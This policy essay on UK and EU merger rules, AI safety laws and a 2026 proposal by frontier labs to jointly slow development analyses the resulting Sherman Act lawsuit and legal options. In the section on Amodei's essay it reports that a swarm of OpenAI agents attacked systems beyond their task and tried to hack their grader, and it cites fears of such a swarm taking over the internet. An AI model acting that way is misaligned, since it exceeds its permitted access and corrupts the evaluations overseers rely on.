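| Combined UK share of supply | At least 25 percent, and the deal must increase it | The same, with an exemption for small companies |
| Large buyer | None | One party has a UK share of at least 33 percent and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

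Anthropic is much larger than it was in 2024. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing the company's filing with American regulators, gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, a total of $33.2 billion. The £100 million threshold is $135 million at $1.35 to the pound, so Anthropic would pass it if British customers accounted for only about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

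*Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in British subscriptions. If that is right, Anthropic might supply a quarter of paid chatbots in the UK by itself, and any deal with another chatbot seller could then meet the share test.

However, the turnover test uses the last completed financial year. For a deal in December 2026 that is presumably 2025, when it is less clear whether Anthropic met the test. Its annualised revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025 and reached $9 billion by the end of the year, so it probably earned at least $2 billion in 2025. To meet the test, nearly 7 percent of its sales would have had to come from the UK if it earned $2 billion, or a little over 3 percent if it earned $4 billion. From January 2027 the 2026 figures will count, and there should be little doubt that Anthropic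 meets the test.

City AM's *Anthropic* reports that turnover at Anthropic's British subsidiary rose from £5 million to £29.5 million, far below the threshold. But the subsidiary's accounts are a poor guide to what British customers spent. Its profit was close to a tenth of turnover in both years, and a margin that steady may mean the American parent was paying the subsidiary for its staff's work.

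The large-buyer test probably matters more than Anthropic's growth. Sidley's *Antitrust/Competition Update* (2025) explains that the two companies need not sell anything similar. Amazon has far more than £350 million in UK turnover. The CMA can describe a product in many ways, so it could very likely find a description under which Amazon supplies a third of the total. If this test had existed in 2024, Anthropic's small sales would probably not have kept the Amazon deal out of review.

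Even then, the CMA would have had to show that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, a question it left open. Google's deal with Anthropic did not qualify for review because the CMA did not find such influence. The CMA normally has only four months to act, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't allow it to review the old investments.

The government also wants to limit the share test to six measures (value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers) and to limit the factors that can show material influence. The CMA relied on the share test for jurisdiction in over three-quarters of its recent first-stage merger cases, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. A bill appeared in the government's programme in May 2026, though Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under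 competition reform* expects little practical difference. The CMA supports most of the package in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, and Menon (2026), in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, sees no sign that the new prime minister will change course.

### Inflection on two lists

Inflection seems to be the harder case, because the CMA did assess it and found it a weak competitor a year after the White House had treated it as a leading developer. Most of the difference comes from when and why each assessed the company. By June 2023, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and was planning a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the efficiency DeepSeek later achieved, a cluster that size could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 16 days.

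Most of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House reasonably listed Inflection because it might build such a model, and the CMA later reasonably discounted it because hardly anyone chose Pi over ChatGPT.

The safety list was already out of date when Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, because Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's staff two months earlier. Inflection's signature added little, since the people there most able to build a frontier model now worked for Microsoft, which also signed.

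Merger officials followed the move more closely. The CMA treated the hiring as a merger, reasoning that technology in this field soon becomes obsolete without further work, so the development team is the core of such a business. A safety regulator could use the same reasoning to identify which organisations can train a dangerous model.

### Open weights as entry and as escape

Competition and safety officials can truly disagree about the release of an open-weight model, because both are judging the same act. Competition authorities mostly welcome such releases. In July 2024 the FTC's technology staff wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice, though they warned that a company might open its models to attract users and close them later. The CMA's principles for the industry include a lasting mix of open and closed business models.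 Customers on OpenRouter have shifted towards open-weight models since 2025, which suggests that these models do compete with closed ones.

A safety regulator may see an unknown number of new holders of the same capability, none of them accountable to the developer. The EU tries to accommodate both views in its AI Act. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption no longer applies, and the developer must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, just as it would for a closed model.

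Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with very large numbers of users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 has such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice means a few of Meta's largest rivals. A competition authority would probably approve of the Commission's condition.

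The AI Act uses a compute threshold to separate releases it encourages from those it treats as risks to manage. The threshold is awkwardly placed; DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, is almost exactly on it. A few weeks of extra work by the developer can therefore change how European law treats a release.

Companies that adapt an open-weight model are easy to miss. Under the same guidelines, a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $5 million of computing at DeepSeek's reported cost. Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests would cost a tiny fraction of that. The one-third rule helps competition by protecting small companies that adapt models for honest purposes, but it does not cover the users whom safety officials fear most.

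American state laws have no special category for open weights. Publishing the weights of a frontier model counts as deploying it under SB 53, so the developer must first publish a report on the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that a large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. The developer must protect these weights from theft but may still choose to publish them. These laws hardly affect the leading open-weight models at present, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models were probably all trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

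The two bodies of law have so far given developers different incentives but seldom contradictory orders. That would change if a developer's tests showed that a model could give serious help with a weapon. The developer of a closed model can block requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model. The Commission can also order the withdrawal of an open-weight model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The cautious decision would be to withhold the weights, which would leave the market with one fewer competitor.

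In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, published a report weighing the effects of open-weight models on competition and safety. It listed the spread of market control beyond a few large developers as a benefit, and help with weapons and cyberattacks as risks. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, but not restrict releases yet. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but an official repeating the review now would have to consider that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on Firefox.

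Delaying the release of a model's weights might be a workable compromise when the risk is cyberattacks. A developer could offer the model through an API for some months, let software makers use it to repair their products, and then publish the weights. Customers with short, simple jobs would lose little by waiting. But delay would help much less with biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take far longer to prepare than software updates. It would also hurt a newcomer that relies on open weights to win its first users.

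### Who pays for safety rules

Critics often argue that safety rules protect the leading companies they are supposed to restrain, because those companies can afford lawyers and testers and newcomers can't. Maldonado calls duties on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk a "compliance tax". Supporters usually reply that most of the new laws put their expensive duties only on large companies.

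Few estimates of compliance costs exist. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. The rules for high-risk AI concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A frontier developer also needs expensive specialists who can test whether its models could help someone develop weapons.

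Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, as a rough estimate shows. According to City AM's figures, Anthropic's UK staff costs came to almost £560,000 per employee, so a compliance team of ten on the same terms would cost about $7.6 million a year. The team size is invented, and a newcomer might pay much less. That amount is 1.5 percent of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

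Compliance still costs little compared with entering the industry. At DeepSeek's reported efficiency, a training run that crosses the American compute threshold would cost about $170 million, and the chips, researchers and failed experiments would cost much more. A newcomer that could afford all this could probably afford ten more employees for compliance. If its revenue were below $500 million, it would have only the basic duties anyway. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. That count is rough, because Brookings also says that no model had passed 10^26 FLOP when xAI's Grok 3 already had.

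The charge is stronger against the AI Act, which has a lower compute threshold and no general exemption for developers with little revenue. The same compliance team would cost nearly half as much each year as a 10^25 FLOP training run at DeepSeek's efficiency. Fines could also hurt small developers more. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of it. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, which almost any covered company could afford.

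The leaders also have an advantage because much of SB 53, as Brookings observes, turns existing practice at the large companies into law, so they were already bearing part of the cost of complying. Exempt companies may also bear some of the cost if customers and investors start to expect safety reports from everyone. Some venture capital investors worry about this, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow.

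A developer would rarely gain by keeping its revenue just below $500 million to avoid extra duties, though Brookings also reports a fear that companies will stay just below thresholds for this reason. If the extra duties cost $7.6 million and the developer keeps 60 cents of each additional dollar of sales, about $13 million of extra revenue would cover them. Only a developer that expected revenue between $500 million and $513 million would gain by staying below the threshold, and a successful AI company would grow through that range in weeks.

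Developers have a stronger incentive to stay below the compute threshold. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26 and probably lose very little capability. If it had never trained a larger model, it would avoid even the basic duties. But SB 53 counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a developer that stopped just short of the threshold could do little further training on that model without crossing it. Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP are not good evidence of avoidance, because Anthropic attributes their lower compute to efficient training and has asked for a lower threshold.

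The two definitions do conflict, though more over exemptions than over costs. A competition authority wants to protect newcomers such as a laboratory with a capable model and no revenue, but that laboratory may be as dangerous as a leading developer. SB 53's two levels of duties partly resolve this conflict. Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write and regularly update. That could spare harmless newcomers, but a small company with a dangerous model would lose its exemption.

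### Merger thresholds for laboratories

*Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) argues that merger law focuses on purchases of control, while technology companies gain power over laboratories through minority stakes and computing contracts. In October 2025, for example, seven months after the CMA closed its review, OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent. Because the CMA had dated Microsoft's material influence to 2019, it could review the new arrangement only if Microsoft had since gained actual control.

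Brazil's competition authority can review deals even when sales fall below the normal revenue thresholds. It used this power to order a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection because it thought the deal resembled an ordinary acquisition. The power is flexible, but companies cannot tell in advance whether they will need approval.

A threshold based on the value of the deal is more predictable. Amazon's investment in Anthropic would exceed any plausible threshold, while Microsoft's small investment in Mistral would fall below it. Germany's threshold didn't cover the Inflection deal, but only because Inflection lacked business in Germany. American companies must report many deals based on their value, but the rules generally count only voting shares, and Amazon's investment converts into non-voting shares. A deal-value threshold therefore helps only if the law also covers non-voting stakes.

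A government could also use the safety regulators' measure and require notice of any large investment in a company that has trained a model above a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered none of the 2024 deals, since no known model had passed it. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered OpenAI, probably Anthropic and possibly Inflection. Efficient developers could stay below it, though less often than under a rule for individual models, because one large training run would bring in the whole company. The British proposals may allow something similar, since "capacity" is on the list of permitted measures and could perhaps include computing capacity.

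Any of these changes would only let the authority review a deal. It would still have to show that the deal harmed competition, and Microsoft's deal with Inflection would presumably have passed. Vaithyanathan also warns that a rule broad enough to catch scattered influence would catch ordinary investments. This is a serious problem for laboratories, which need to raise billions of dollars.

Other proposals would separate the layers of the industry, for example by barring cloud companies from developing foundation models or chip designers from investing in AI developers. Another would extend the EU's Digital Markets Act to cloud computing and foundation models. Separation would make AI developers more independent, but a strict version would force Google to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, so it might remove one frontier developer to protect the others.

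For now, authorities mostly act after a company has used its power. In June 2026, for instance, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants.

### Sharing what each regulator knows

Competition and safety regulators each hold information that the other could use. In its Amazon investigation, the CMA learned what share of Anthropic's computing came from Amazon, how much Anthropic sold in the UK and which rights Amazon had obtained. It removed all three from the published decision as commercial secrets. The computing share and Amazon's rights would help a safety regulator judge who could influence or interrupt a training run. The AI Safety Institute had test results that might have helped the CMA identify which models were similar in ability.

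The EU's AI Act already requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to report to competition authorities each year anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. It doesn't require competition authorities to report back, and the duty matters less for foundation models, which the Commission supervises itself through its AI Office. But the Commission is also the EU's competition authority, so the officials responsible for foundation models and for competition at least work for the same institution.

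One risk of sharing is that a developer that voluntarily lets a government test its model might stop if the results could be used in a merger case against it. Limiting the exchange to a few facts, such as who owns a developer, who supplies its computing and whether it has crossed a threshold, would avoid most of this problem. Safety officials would also have learned from those facts in the spring of 2024 that Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft.

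## Agreements between frontier labs to slow down

Developers can also share safety information with one another. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed that they go much further and agree to limit how fast they improve their models. A safety regulator concerned with only a few developers might welcome such an agreement, but a competition authority would see it as rivals agreeing to compete less.

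### From September to December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

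The essay proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between developers would be legally difficult. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the essay called for the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

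Leaders of the other three labs endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the proposal was just another attempt to get rules that served the companies.

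In an interview the day before the essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman favoured a coordinated slowdown with rivals, perhaps including Meta, and hinted that talks had begun (Kahn 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether such coordination would break antitrust law (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*), but Altman said the company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

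The American government was mostly hostile. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would be barriers to entry that protected the leading companies. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

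RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said on September 14 that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they caused conflict with other countries. Her defence of the existing rules does not settle how the Commission would judge a pact between developers. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sounded more welcoming. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports a plan to bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development.

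Four subscribers sued the labs on September 18. At the end of the month, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. A day later, news broke that the FTC would investigate AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October, the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

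By November, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and to pace the frontier more generally. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders were still asking developers to agree on shared limits, with perplexity as one possible measure. Congress does not seem to have passed an antitrust exemption by early December. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that regulators in the United States and Europe are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry.

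### Buist v. Anthropic

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs claim that their subscriptions are worth less if the four companies have agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States, and they are seeking an order stopping the alleged agreement and damages of three times any loss they can prove.

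Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that requesting a waiver proves the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

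These are still allegations, and the public statements are weaker evidence than the complaint suggests. Nobody named a speed, a date or a way to detect cheating, and Hassabis said the details remained open. The companies may have agreed that there is a danger without agreeing to act on it. American courts also require more than similar behaviour by competitors, since each may have decided independently that slowing down was wise. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between rivals, but they could have been discussing how to test models, and he did not name SpaceXAI. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, an analysis written by ChatGPT, reports that the complaint also alleges a working group that had operated since July. If the group kept minutes, they could decide the case.

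Harm would also be hard to prove. The subscribers sued six days after the essay, too soon for a slower research programme to have made ChatGPT noticeably worse than it would otherwise have been. To get damages, they would have to compare the product they received with a hypothetical one built without the agreement. Their claim for an order to stop the agreement looks stronger, because it requires only a threat of future loss.

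Press accounts of the complaint focus on the alleged agreement, not on a relevant market. Judging by the proposed class, one possible market is paid chatbot subscriptions. The plaintiffs would have an obvious reason to avoid defining a market, because the users in *Bryant v. Microsoft* argued for one at length and a judge still dismissed their antitrust claim. How much the subscribers need to prove about a market depends on which of two legal rules the court applies.

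### When a court needs a market

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal. Under this per se rule, a plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement. The companies cannot defend it by showing that they have a small market share or that their prices were reasonable. The rule covers agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output, because courts have learned from long experience that these almost always harm customers.

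Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies must show that it also benefits competition, for example by improving a product. The plaintiff can then reply that the companies could have achieved this benefit in a less harmful way. Plaintiffs usually prove harm indirectly, by showing that the companies have power in a relevant market, which requires defining that market.

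The subscribers would presumably argue that a slowdown restricts output because the labs would produce less progress. But courts are reluctant to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have rarely seen, and no court has much experience with agreements about the speed of AI research. The outcome would depend heavily on the terms. If four labs agreed not to release a new model before March, a court might well condemn the agreement outright. If they adopted a common test for dangerous behaviour and each remained free to pass it as quickly as it could, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, as courts normally do to technical standards.

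Even under the rule of reason, the subscribers might not need to define a precise market. In a 1986 case, dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The Supreme Court accepted direct evidence that the agreement had denied insurers something they wanted, without requiring a detailed market analysis. The Court's later decision in *Ohio v. American Express* usually requires plaintiffs to define a market, but that case concerned a company's terms for the merchants it served, and the Court distinguished such terms from agreements between competitors.

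Without such direct evidence, the market boundary could decide the case, because the labs could look powerful or fairly weak depending on which figures the judge found relevant. Epoch AI estimates that the four defendants had about 84 percent of the computing power of the five largest frontier developers at the end of 2025, but only about 32 percent of the world total. On OpenRouter, closed models from all developers together accounted for less than a third of the tokens attributed to named models by the end of August 2026. But most Americans who pay for a leading chatbot pay OpenAI.

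European law similarly treats some agreements as unlawful "by object", meaning the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. The EU treaty specifically lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits, so an agreement to slow down could carry more legal risk in the EU than in California.

### Safety as a defence

The labs' best-known obstacle in American law is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work, and that people would die in badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence. Under the ruling, companies may argue that an agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition is too dangerous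 in their industry. The Court observed that many products can injure people if badly made, and that exempting them all would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

Amodei's essay makes an argument very close to the one the engineers lost. He warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters argue that a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, so the labs have to move together. To an antitrust lawyer, rivals who all hold back so that none of them loses business are behaving like a cartel. Amodei asked for a waiver, which suggests that Anthropic did not expect the safety argument to work in court.

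Under the decision, the labs could still argue that customers can't judge for themselves whether an AI agent is safe, and that a common test would improve competition by letting them compare products and buy with more confidence. This argument supports shared tests, published results and perhaps a minimum standard, but it doesn't obviously support a limit on how capable a model may become after it has passed the test.

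The European Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions is the closest modern case about slowing a technology down. For just over five years, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required, although all of them could have. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. It reduced the fines by a fifth because it had never before treated cooperation on technical development alone as a cartel.

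The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas the labs say they would hold back a dangerous one. A pact to limit the engine power of cars would be a better comparison. However, the legal objection was that competitors had removed the uncertainty about one another's technical plans, and a pact on the pace of AI would do that too. The Commission also told the carmakers which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the filler neck of the tank and discussing quality standards for AdBlue. A shared format for reporting incidents with AI agents seems much more like standardising the filler neck than agreeing on the tank size.

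European law can also excuse a restrictive agreement if its benefits are large enough and customers get a fair share of them. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement in which manufacturers with more than 90 percent of European washing machine sales promised to stop making or importing the least efficient machines. It estimated that the benefits to society from lower pollution were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. Unlike a limit on progress at the frontier, the agreement still let the manufacturers compete to make the best machine. An agreement between labs not to sell models that fail a safety test would be a closer match.

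### Can a pact be harmless and still work?

The market question also bears on both sides' beliefs about safety, because a pact among four labs seems able to slow the technology only if it also harms some customers. If many developers offer models that customers readily accept in place of the leaders', customers could switch to a developer that was still improving its models quickly. The pact would then do them little harm, but it would also do little to slow the technology. If only the four can build the most capable models, and some customers need those models, the pact could slow the technology, but those customers would have nowhere else to go.

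The labs' defence on market power would weaken their safety case for slowing down. To show that they lacked market power, they would point to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and to how many customers already use those companies' models. The better those models are, the less reason there is to think that a slowdown by four American labs would make anyone safer. SpaceXAI is also suing OpenAI in Texas for monopolising a chatbot market, so a judge in California might ask why it was defining the market much more broadly there.

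The critics have a similar problem, because two of their arguments are hard to reconcile. The subscribers need to show that nobody outside the four could quickly supply what the four withheld under the pact. Sacks warns that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. If Chinese developers can catch up quickly, subscribers will soon have good alternatives and their losses will be small. Sacks and the subscribers don't have to agree, but a government that adopted both arguments would need to reconcile them.

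The market for AI models can be national even when the technology is developed worldwide. An American bank or government department may be unable to use a Chinese model, or may not trust one. A pact to slow down could then seriously harm these customers even though models elsewhere kept improving. That would be the worst result for both antitrust and safety regulators, since customers would lose out and dangerous capabilities would barely be delayed.

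Labs might avoid the antitrust problem by agreeing to restrict only things that customers don't buy, such as letting AI systems design their successors without supervision. Customers would still get whatever models the labs had finished, and the restriction would directly address the danger. This is probably the labs' best argument that an agreement could be useful without harming competition, but it works only in the short run. If AI speeds up research as much as Amodei thinks, restricting that use will eventually mean fewer product improvements too, which would harm competition in innovation.

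### How much time a lag buys

The argument also leaves out how long developers outside the pact would need to catch up. Most customers may be content with a six-month-old model, which makes the market broad, but outside developers may need another six months to build the next frontier model. A pact could therefore slow the frontier for a while even in a market with many sellers.

Suppose the developers outside the pact are L months behind and keep their old speed, while the labs inside it slow to a fraction s of theirs. Then:

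months until the outsiders catch up = L / (1 − s)

A pact among frontier labs to slow down cannot delay the frontier by more than the lag of the closest developer outside it. If that lag is six months and the labs work at half speed, the outsider catches up after 12 months. By then the labs have made six months' worth of progress instead of 12, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If the labs work at three-quarters speed, the outsider takes 24 months to catch up, and if they stop completely, it takes six. The delay to the frontier is still six months in both cases.

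Amodei recognised this limit, writing in a passage Berkowitz quotes that the lead over authoritarian countries restricts how much democratic ones can slow down. But he also hoped for "even an extra year or two" to work on safety, and developers and researchers in 2026 reported lags of only about three to seven months. A pact among the four labs would therefore not be enough by itself. Meta, which came fourth in the November user votes, might be even closer behind, which is presumably one reason Altman wanted it included.

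A six-month delay could still be useful. If the kind of swarm Amodei fears is six months of progress away, the delay would double the time available to repair software and improve monitoring. It would be much less useful if the labs spent the time preparing their next products.

The same delay would hurt some customers. At the doubling time METR reported, labs starting with a model that can handle 24 hours of human work would have one that can handle about 240 hours after a year at full speed, or about 76 hours after a year at half speed. A company that needed help with month-long projects would have to wait, and no outsider could serve it sooner. A company that uses AI for jobs of an hour or two would hardly notice, unless the leading labs also used the slowdown to raise prices.

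These figures assume that the outsiders don't slow down when the leaders do. If the outsiders learn partly by imitating the leaders' models, they might slow down too, and the pact would gain more time. But customers and investors impatient with the labs might give the outsiders more money, and skilled researchers might move to them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Exemptions, guidance and public limits

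A lab can slow down on its own, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Anthropic, for example, did not need anyone's permission to admit outside evaluators. Labs can also ask Congress for regulation or an exemption without breaking antitrust law, and the subscribers say they do not object to that. It is harder to find a lawful way for competitors to slow down together.

| Approach | Protection from government cases | Protection from private lawsuits |
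|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms |
| General guidance from the antitrust agencies | In practice, if the labs follow it | None |
| Business review letter on a specific plan | In practice, while the facts stay the same | None |
| Limits that the government sets and enforces | Yes, for obeying the law | Yes, for obeying the law |

An exemption gives the most certainty to a pact that the labs design themselves. In 2015, Congress similarly protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but sharing such information is very different from agreeing on the speed of research. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "safety conversations", while Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover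 limits on progress, so the labs would need the broad exemption to carry out all of Amodei's second step.

Opponents have good reasons to be wary of the broad version, even if the safety concerns are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain from an agreement that slows everyone else. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. A company can be right about a danger and still profit from the remedy, and the complaint in *Buist* doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

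Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave more room for it than the debate about a waiver suggests. One American law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The four labs could probably use this law to study why agents cheat on their tests, but it would help much less with an agreement to do less research.

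The antitrust agencies could also publish guidance, as they did in 2014, when they said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A lab wanting a more specific answer could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 the department used one to let drug companies share information about their capacity to make COVID-19 antibody treatments, on the condition that they did not discuss prices. These letters are quick, and the department can limit them to particular facts. But they do not bind private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* subscribers could have sued even if the labs had received one.

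Guidance would be most useful for modest cooperation that already worries lawyers. Earlier in 2026, ProMarket published a warning that Project Glasswing, an alliance whose members share sensitive information and best practices, risked violating section 1. If ordinary security work draws such warnings, labs may be avoiding useful conversations that no competition authority would want to prevent.

The Defense Production Act gives the president another power that would suit a pact better. The government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them get a defence against antitrust claims, whether from the government or from subscribers. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the same purpose. But an administration that talks about moat-digging is unlikely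 to offer this protection, and the White House accord does not by itself provide it. Encouragement from officials is generally no defence in either American or European law, so an invitation from von der Leyen would not make a pact lawful.

If a government sets the limits, the labs don't have to agree with each other, because each obeys the law separately, as it already does with the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe had already put much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. Amodei's November essay moves toward government limits, which are the better course if legislators are willing, since elected governments would then decide how much progress to give up for safety. This would also address the subscribers' complaint that private companies were making that decision among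 themselves.

Legislation wouldn't answer Ferguson, who objected to the regulations as much as the exemption. The leading labs could still lobby for limits that they could easily meet but newcomers could not. Legislators would also need officials who could tell whether a lab was exceeding a limit, and developers disagree about what to measure. Antitrust guidance could come sooner and would help with shared tests and incident reports.

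Whether Congress passed an exemption or a limit, it would also have to decide which developers to cover. An exemption for four named labs would gain no more time than the fifth lab needed to catch up. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably miss DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models largely determine how long that would take, and American law could not easily bind them anyway. Including more developers would make a pact more effective but leave customers with fewer alternatives. An exemption that expired after a few months unless the government renewed it would at least make officials check whether developers outside the pact had caught up.
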